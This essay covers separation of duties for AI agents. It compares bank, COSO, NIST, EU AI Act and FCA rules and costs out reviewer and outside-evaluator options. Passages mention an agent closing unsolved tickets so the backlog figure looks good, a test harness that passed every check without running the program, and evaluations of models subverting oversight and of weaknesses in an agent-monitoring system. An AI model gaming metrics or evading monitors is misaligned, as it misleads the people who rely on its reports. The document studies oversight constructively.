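In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge almost unchanged. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But in the section on validation, the agencies no longer ask for staff without a stake in the result. They wrote instead that the quality of validation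 depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

The two texts are closer than that sentence suggests. The 2011 guidance already treated critical review, and the action that followed it, as the sign of good validation. The 2026 guidance still asks banks to consider conflicts of interest when they assign roles, for instance where developers and validators have different incentives. However, a bank whose validators report to the head of the business that uses the model can now cite the 2026 wording in its defence.

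SR 26-2 also lets the frequency of review vary with the model, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

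### Agents outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to use their ordinary risk management to determine suitable controls for these systems.

The exclusion changes little for many agents, because both versions define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. An agent that answers customers' emails would hardly have counted as a model in 2011 either. An agent that scores loan applications probably would have, so the exclusion matters more for that kind of agent. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of these systems while regulators hold back.

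In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. By early December, they did not seem to have issued a formal request for information inviting public comment on how to supervise generative and agentic AI, though one could have gone unnoticed.

Others want regulators to move faster. In September, state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The same month, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise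 about 79% of US banks.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mostly to generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers ordinary AI. The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Riskier uses may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC points out that a simple agent with permission to start payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

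This is a reasonable way to decide where an independent judge is worth paying for, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it.

The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. It is unclear from the disclosure whether that person also decided what the framework should contain.

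### COSO's named owner

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint venture of five accounting and auditing associations. Many companies base their internal controls on its general framework. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, the voluntary guidance COSO published in February 2026, covers agents as well. It recommends that each tool have a named owner who is responsible for the tool's objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to change it.

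The support manager would be an obvious owner for her agent. She would then set its goal, decide what could go wrong and choose the checks. COSO also suggests tying people's performance objectives to AI results where relevant, including how widely staff adopt the AI and how accurate it is. An owner with such objectives would benefit from good figures.

There are good reasons to give each AI tool a single owner. COSO worries that generative AI is so easy to adopt that staff will start using it without telling anyone. No one is responsible for fixing a tool without an owner, and when several people share ownership, each may assume that another is monitoring it.

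COSO's guidance also recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system's settings from the authority to approve or review its outputs. It advises companies to treat prompts as part of a system's configuration, with a version history and an approval process. An agent's brief is usually a prompt, so together these recommendations would stop whoever writes the brief from judging the result, a stricter separation than anything in the bank guidance.

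COSO's examples suggest that it didn't intend to go that far. In one, a legal department uses an AI assistant to extract clauses from contracts. Before the assistant handles a new type of clause, the department runs a side-by-side pilot, and the tool's owner reviews the results. In another, a programmer has AI write some code and then reviews it. In both, the person who judges the AI's work probably also decided what it should do.

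Other examples are stricter. A retrained expense-monitoring model can't return to service until both the control owner and the reviewers sign off. Several people must approve any change to the confidence level at which an accounting agent posts entries without human review.

One way to reconcile all this is to make the owner responsible for ensuring that someone else carries out a review. But an owner who chooses the reviewer and writes the acceptance criteria still strongly influences the verdict, as the factories in Gujarat did when they hired their own auditors.

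COSO calls for independent reviewers for forecasts and other outputs that need a lot of judgement, but doesn't define independence. It leaves questioning an owner's goals mainly to the board and to committees that oversee AI, which should be able to challenge assumptions and ask for independent validation. That could work if they hear about problems from someone other than the owner. At Wells Fargo, the board's Risk Committee asked about firings for sales abuses, and the business gave it an incomplete figure.

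COSO is more precise about what a reviewer should look at. For controls over financial reporting, it contrasts two managers who use AI to match accounting entries to supporting documents. The first approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output, while the second has someone redo the matching for all or a sample of the entries. COSO says the first manager is relying on the AI and so needs stronger evidence that it works, including a record of the prompt and the model version. By this test, the support manager was relying on her agent when she looked at the backlog figure, because the agent's own closures had produced it.

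### Divided access and two-person checks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies must use. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify which duties need different people, document them, and set up system access to enforce the division. The control is meant to make it harder for someone to abuse legitimate access without an accomplice. One of NIST's examples is that the people who manage access to a system shouldn't also manage its audit records.

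AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. An agency could assign "writes the agent's brief" and "accepts the agent's work" to different people, and would then have to set permissions to match. It could also separate only doing the work from checking it, as a security team worried about theft probably would. Permissions also control accounts rather than people. At Bashi AI, agents used the technical lead's account, so permissions did not guarantee a second human decision.

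Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system at a stadium that compares faces in the crowd with a list of banned fans. The operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's original text applied this rule from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

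The word "separately" matters because a second check easily loses its independence, as nurses' double checks of medicines often do. But the Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks. If lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can also waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

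Article 14(5) therefore separates the AI system from the two people who check its matches, but it does not require those people to be independent of whoever decided what the system should look for. If the stadium has put an innocent fan on its list, both people can correctly confirm that the face matches, and the stadium will still turn away the wrong person. The rule catches execution errors by the software but not specification errors in the list.

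### Responsibility without a rule on roles

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks this creates and which controls it needs, day to day and under stress.

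The expectations that Albu describes don't cover who inside a firm should check an agent's work, so they don't require firms to separate the doer from the checker or the goal-setter from the evaluator. Much of the guidance covers matters such as which services need authorisation and how a firm should deal with a customer who sends an agent to make a payment. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. Somebody has to write those limits into the brief, but they don't determine who judges the result.

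This approach could still catch some specification errors. Albu notes that the FCA referred firms to its Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers pursue their financial goals. If the support manager worked at a bank, she would have to consider whether closing unsolved tickets harmed customers, even if the backlog figure looked good. She would still be judging her own project, but partly by a standard she hadn't written and couldn't relax.

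Holding senior managers responsible also partly fits Fama and Jensen's argument that decision-makers need less independent evaluation when they bear the losses from bad decisions. But a manager who risks a penalty still bears much less of the loss than customers might.

The texts compare as follows.

| Text | Status | Separates doer from checker? | Separates goal-setter from evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
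| SR 11-7 (2011) | Guidance, replaced in April 2026 | Generally yes | Nearly, by excluding a model's users and anyone with a stake |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Guidance that regulators don't enforce | Asks for enough independence to stay objective | No fixed rule |
| COSO (2026) | Voluntary | Yes | Yes if a brief counts as a setting, but some examples point the other way |
| NIST AC-5 | Applies to most US federal systems | If the organisation chooses to | If the organisation chooses to |
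| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Law, with possible exemptions | Yes, with two checkers | No |
| FCA (2026), as Albu reports it | Expectations, alongside the binding Consumer Duty | No rule reported | No rule reported |

### Whether to judge the rigour or the structure

The clearest disagreement is between the two versions of the bank guidance. The agencies attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and emphasise that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another.

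There is a good case for their position. Separate departments did a poor job of checking at both Société Générale and Wells Fargo. In ACFE's fraud survey, review by managers was associated with a larger difference in losses than an independent audit committee was.

Expertise is also scarce. A bank may employ only a few people who understand a complicated model, and most of them may have helped build it. An expert with a slight conflict of interest will often find more problems than an outsider who can't follow the mathematics. A strict rule about structure also encourages a company to do only what the rule formally requires.

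Rigour is hard to see from outside. An examiner can find out in an afternoon who reports to whom and whose bonus depends on a model, but to judge whether a review was rigorous, the examiner has to read it closely and probably repeat part of it.

SR 11-7 suggested looking at what happened after a review, since a validator whose reviews never lead to changes may not be looking very hard. This check works better when errors are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer catches 80% of an agent's errors, a careless one catches 10%, and each checks 20 results. If 10% of the results contain an error, the careful reviewer has a 19% chance of finding nothing wrong and the careless one has an 82% chance, so a clean report is a reason for suspicion. If only 1% contain an error, the chances are 85% and 98%, and readers can learn almost nothing about the reviewer from a clean report.

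An outsider usually doesn't know how common the errors are, because measuring that is the reviewer's job. Rechecks like those in Gujarat would help, but someone has to pay for them and act on them. Under SR 26-2, banks are supposed to judge validation by its rigour, but they no longer face the threat of supervisory criticism if they don't follow the guidance. In many cases, banks will decide for themselves whether their reviews are rigorous enough, even though they have a stake in the answer.

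The dispute over enforcement goes beyond models. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Such policies matter more when reviews are judged by their rigour, since an examiner can no longer point to a clear breach of a structural rule and has to defend an opinion.

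Structure is easier for an examiner to observe, but it may not be what matters. An organisation chart shows who has authority over a reviewer and may hint at the reviewer's stake in the result, but it can't show whether the reviewer shares the goal-setter's assumptions or has read the material under review. The 2011 guidance was therefore right to ask for both a reviewer without a stake and evidence of critical review. Dropping the requirement that the reviewer have no stake makes most sense where a competent outsider regularly repeats some of the work.

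Neither approach ensures that anyone questions the goal. An examiner could check whether reviewers ever look beyond the brief by asking the company for a case in which a review led someone to change the brief.

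## Which separations an agent deployment needs

A company that wants someone to look beyond the brief has roughly six options, and it doesn't have to start by creating a department. The cheapest option takes the goal-setter about an hour. The table shows what each would cost, using invented figures for an agent that closes 3,000 support tickets a month. A reviewer costs $60 an hour and reads a ticket in five minutes, so each review costs $5.

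| Option | What it adds to independence | Errors it mainly catches | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter writes acceptance criteria before the work starts | Very little, though a stake has less room to bend the standard | Execution errors | $60 |
| Someone else writes the criteria | Freedom from some of the goal-setter's assumptions | Specification errors, before they do harm | $120 |
| A second person reviews a sample | Depends on the person; a deputy adds almost nothing | Common errors of either kind | $250 a month for 50 tickets |
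| A second person reviews every high-stakes result | Also depends on the person | Rare, expensive errors, before release | $750 a month for 150 tickets |
| A review group has its own reporting line | Freedom from the goal-setter's authority | Errors that a subordinate would hesitate to report | $19,000 a month for two people |
| Outside evaluators come in | Freedom from some assumptions that the whole company shares | Errors that nobody inside has noticed | $48,000 for two people for three weeks, at $200 an hour |

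The price jumps from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands after the fourth option, so it makes sense to find out what the cheaper options miss before paying for the others.

### Writing the standard before the work

Suppose the support manager writes down in advance that a ticket counts as solved only if the customer confirms the fix or doesn't write back within two weeks. If she later settles for the backlog figure, she will notice that she has lowered her standard. But she could just as easily have chosen "backlog below 1,000" as her criterion, and writing it down early would then have committed her to the wrong measure.

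People also tend to revise their criteria once they read results, so she needs to be able to change them. If she records the date and reason for each change, somebody can check later whether the changes always favoured the agent.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) presents a test kit for AI agents that would help banks check their credit models. Three earlier versions of the kit passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62) but contained nine defects in total. In one version, the part that was supposed to compare two programs never ran the program under test, so every comparison passed. Ahmadi Achachlouei found most of these defects by reviewing the design again with help from AI. This shows that authors can find their own mistakes, but they can't take a passing score on their own tests as evidence that there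 are none.

Having someone other than the manager write the criteria takes slightly more effort, but it probably brings the most benefit for the effort of any separation on the list. A support worker who talks to customers every day is unlikely to define success as a smaller backlog. The manager should explain the purpose but not share the target, because someone who hears "we need to get below 1,000" will write criteria for getting below 1,000. She can add her own criteria, since she may know about the large client who hates form letters, but she should have to give a reason for removing any.

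### How many results to review

A second person who reads a random sample can find flaws that nobody thought to write a criterion for. If a share *f* of accepted results has the flaw, and the reviewer spots it with probability *d* each time, the chance that *n* reviews find it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ.

If 2% of accepted results share a flaw and the reviewer spots it half the time, each review has a 1% chance of finding it. At $5 per review, 50 reviews would cost the company $250 and give it about a 40% chance of finding the flaw. A 95% chance would take 299 reviews and cost about $1,500.

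| Share of results with the flaw | How often the reviewer spots it | Chance that 50 reviews find it | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half the time | 39% | 299 |
| 2% | Always | 64% | 149 |
| 10% | Half the time | 92% | 59 |
| 30% | Half the time | Over 99% | 19 |
| Any | Never | 0% | No number is enough |

Sampling therefore finds common flaws quickly but works poorly for rare ones. The support manager's mistake was a common flaw. If 30% of the closed tickets were unsolved, a reader who spots half of the unsolved tickets they read would probably need to read fewer than 20 to find one, which is about an hour and a half of work.

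A reviewer is more likely to find a flaw by checking where flaws are likely, for example in tickets that the agent closed without a reply from the customer. If the flaw affects 10% of those tickets, reviewing 59 of them gives the same chance of finding it as reviewing 299 tickets chosen at random from the whole set. The reviewer, rather than the goal-setter, should draw the sample, and some of it should still be random because the reviewer's guess about where to look may rest on the same assumptions as the brief.

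The formula also assumes that each review is a fresh chance to notice the flaw. "Half the time" could instead mean that half of all reviewers would always recognise the flaw and the other half never would. In that case, one reviewer has about a 32% chance of finding a 2% flaw in 50 reviews, and that chance can't rise above 50% however many tickets they read. A company in this position should add a second reader with different knowledge rather than enlarge the sample.

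A sample without failures is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Ahmadi Achachlouei uses the same arithmetic to work out how many tests an agent must pass before a bank can trust it. After 12 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 independent tests without a failure, and variants of one case don't count as independent. Likewise, a company learns less from fifty tickets if they all come from one client.

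### Reviewing every high-stakes result

By the time checking a sample of results reveals a problem, the agent has usually repeated it many times. If the results are hard to undo, a person should review each one before release. Whether this is worth the money depends on the agent's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches. With a 2% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors, one review in a hundred prevents a mistake, so a $5 review pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $500.

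If the goal-setter alone decides which results are high-stakes, she will include only the dangers she has thought of, and the reviewer will never see the others. It is safer to define high-stakes results by plain facts, such as the amount of money involved or whether the agent's action can be undone, and to let the reviewer add other cases.

A reviewer who passes 150 good results in a row is likely to start skimming. The company could slip a few known errors into the queue each month and count how many the reviewer catches. Without this test, the company would have to guess the catch rate used in the sampling formula.

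The main argument for a group with its own reporting line is that a second person who works for the goal-setter may see a problem and say nothing. Wells Fargo is an obvious example of this risk. Two full-time reviewers are hard to justify for one support agent, but spread over 20 agents they cost less than $1,000 a month per agent, which starts to look reasonable. The group also needs the power to stop a release and access to more than the briefs. Without these, the company would be spending $19,000 a month on reviewers who can safely report little more than that the backlog is below 1,000.

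### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 3,000 tickets for very little money, which seems to solve the sampling problem. If 2% of the tickets are flawed, a reviewer with only a 5% chance of spotting each of the 60 flawed tickets would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would probably flag some sound tickets too. If it flagged 2% of them, a person would have to read about 62 flagged tickets to find three flawed ones. That is still more than twice the rate of finding flaws by reading tickets at random.

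This only works if the AI reviewer can recognise the flaw, and there are two common reasons why it might not be able to.

An AI reviewer isn't independent of the goal-setter if the goal-setter writes its instructions. If the support manager tells the reviewer to confirm that every closure followed her brief, it will read 3,000 tickets, correctly report that they did, and miss the error in the brief itself. The remedy, as with criteria, is to have someone else write the instructions. A support worker might tell the reviewer to quote each customer's problem and the sentence that solved it, and to flag the ticket if it can't find one. This requires giving the reviewer the customers' messages, and preferably not the brief.

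The other is that the worker and the reviewer may be the same model. A model that took "closed" to mean "solved" while doing the work may well do so again when reviewing it. In terms of the earlier error model, their misses overlap. A company can measure the overlap on its own tasks by giving the reviewer errors that people have found in the agent's work, along with errors that a different model made on similar tasks. If the reviewer catches 60% of the other model's errors but only 30% of the agent's, the company should change the reviewer.

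*Agentic Separation of duties*, an opinion post by ctoadvisor without data, warns that companies will put a coding agent, a reviewing agent and an approving agent on one platform and believe they have created checks and balances. It recommends separate models, and also separate owners with different incentives and the authority to block a decision. That seems right to me about incentives and authority, but using different models doesn't guarantee different assumptions, because two models from rival companies can still be given the same faulty brief.

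Reported catch rates for AI reviewers can also mislead. Ahmadi Achachlouei shows this by testing five scripted reviewers, none of them a real AI agent, on six invented cases containing five faults. Ordinary automated checks already find three of the faults, so a script that only repeats their findings catches three out of five. It also judges four of the six cases correctly. A script that accepts everything the model's developer says gets the same scores, even though three of the developer's statements are false. When the author extends the automated checks to find one more fault, the script that repeats their findings catches four out of five without being changed.

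A company comparing AI reviewers should therefore count only the errors that its existing tests miss. The script that accepts the developer's claims also fairly represents an AI reviewer that treats the brief as correct. The study didn't test any real AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how often they behave like either script.

The same paper gives a formula for when an AI reviewer saves money. If setting it up costs *C*, it handles *N* reviews, each review costs *c* to run, and staff cost *r* an hour, it has to save more than

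(*C*/*N* + *c*) ÷ *r*

hours per review, after subtracting the time people spend checking its findings. With the paper's figures of $100,000 to set up, $100 per review and $150 an hour, it must save 67 hours per review if the bank does 10 reviews, and 14 hours if it does 50. Support tickets are far more favourable. With an invented set-up cost of $6,000, spread over 36,000 tickets a year, and five cents to read each one, the reviewer only has to save about 13 seconds a ticket.

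A person may still need to check what an AI reviewer reports. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper on record-keeping for agents, treats an auditing agent's finding as a claim that needs the same scrutiny as the records behind it, since somebody may have misconfigured the auditor or tampered with what it reads. A sensible arrangement lets the AI reviewer flag results but leaves approval to people.

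### Outside evaluators on the company's terms

Two leading AI companies recently brought in outside evaluators to assess AI models and safety practices, and published many of the terms. That is a bigger job than judging closed tickets, but each company is in much the same position as a goal-setter because it decides what to build and often what counts as safe enough.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require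 some redactions but can't veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. The table compares three sets of terms, taken from the evaluators' own accounts.

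| Evaluator | What it examines | Who can redact | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a section of Anthropic's own risk report | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, within agreed access | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
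| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal tests of model behaviour; OpenAI decides on any further access | OpenAI may request it for non-public information | Results on released models only |

The right to publish is valuable even when the company can redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR also said publicly that it was plausible those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who reached the same view might have had no way to publish it.

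Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but the company with the most to lose from the evidence also decided how much of it outsiders would see. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

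OpenAI kept more control over what its evaluators could look at. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and that their six weeks of access is not comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. She thinks such conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

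The terms also differ between evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities, but within one training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, the group that Von Arx founded, said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

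These evaluators mostly do well on stake. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR takes none for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. They do less well on authority. The company can't fire them, but it can decline to invite them back, and without access they can evaluate little. Transluce has one good safeguard against this, since its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also complain to that committee directly.

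Outsiders are most useful for questioning assumptions, but they need a standard to judge against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify. If so, an evaluator must either accept the company's own definition of success or work one out, which takes far more time than checking against an existing definition.

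All this is expensive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though that pays for much more than company assessments. Smaller assessments can still be productive. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A company that hires outsiders to evaluate its support agent can also copy the better terms of the larger assessments at no extra cost. It should let the evaluators pick their own sample and talk to whomever they like, and their full report should go to someone above the manager.

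### The support department, a payment agent and a one-person firm

The support department can meet nearly all its needs with the options that take little work. A support worker writes the criteria, and for the first few days the agent only drafts its replies, so that a bad brief doesn't affect customers. The manager and the analyst who studies renewals then each read the same 20 tickets and write down their verdicts before comparing them. The analyst doesn't report to the manager and has no stake in the backlog. This takes about a day of staff time in total. If they disagree about what counts as solved, they have probably found the specification error.

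An agent that pays suppliers needs a different arrangement, because its mistakes are mostly execution errors and somebody might want to steal. Software can compare most payments with invoices, orders and contracts, but people should review the large ones. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a review costs $10. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $12,500. The company should add up payments to the same supplier before applying this limit, so that a thief can't avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones. It should also review a sample of the payments below the limit.

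Traditional separation of duties applies when an agent handles payments. Anyone who can add a supplier or change the agent's instructions shouldn't also be able to release money, and the agent doesn't count as a second person.

The reviewer also needs an independent source for the rules. *ContextNest* gives the invented example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had replaced a year earlier, because the old document was still in its files. A reviewer who works from the same files would approve the supplier too. Finding missing payments also requires an independent source. Brömme suggests measuring a log's completeness as the share of expected events that someone has confirmed, and warns against taking the expected number from the log itself. If an agent forgets to pay 10 of 200 invoices, its own records will show 190 payments out of 190. The list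 of invoices has to come from somewhere else, such as the suppliers' statements.

In a one-person firm, like that of the freelance translator with the invoicing tool, nobody else can take on half the duties. Brömme says that small teams can approximate separation with separate keys, outside audit services and observers who can look but not change anything. The translator could keep her bank login away from the agent and approve each payment on her phone. Her accountant could have read-only access to her account and spend an hour every quarter checking a sample chosen by the translator or, better, by the accountant. If the agent sends invoices, the translator can ask a friendly client to read the first few carefully.

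These are compensating controls, and they cover some risks better than others. A separate key prevents an agent from spending money without her, but it won't help her notice that she asked for the wrong thing. For that she needs another person, if only for an hour. Two freelancers could test each other's tools for free, and their friendship hardly matters because they are looking for honest mistakes. She can also write her criteria one day and judge the result a day or two later, which is free but a poor substitute for another person. This may be enough for her own invoices, since she bears most of the loss herself. It isn't enough for a tool that handles her clients' addresses. For that, she should pay someone to check the tool's security or use a product that somebody else has already tested.

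### Where the goal-setter should stay the judge

Much of what people ask agents to do doesn't need a second judge. If a second reader costs $10 and prevents a mistake one time in a hundred, the review is worth paying for only when the mistake would cost more than $1,000. Large payments can meet that threshold, but a draft memo doesn't, because a bad one can be replaced in a few minutes by asking for another. A prototype that nobody else will use is similar.

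The goal-setter should also decide matters of taste, such as whether she likes a poster. A colleague can still check the poster's date, spelling and photo licence.

The person who set the goal is the right person to answer an agent's questions during the work. Even where someone else has the final decision, she should be able to reject a result that the reviewer would accept. The case where the reviewer objects and she disagrees is harder, because the reviewer may not know what she was trying to do. If the work is cheap and reversible, she need only answer the objection in writing. If it is expensive, someone senior to her should read both sides.

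Work is reversible only if its mistakes are easy to correct and someone notices them while correcting them still helps. People tend to overlook the second condition. A wrong formula in a budget spreadsheet takes a minute to fix, but if nobody opens the spreadsheet again until December, the company will already have spent the money.
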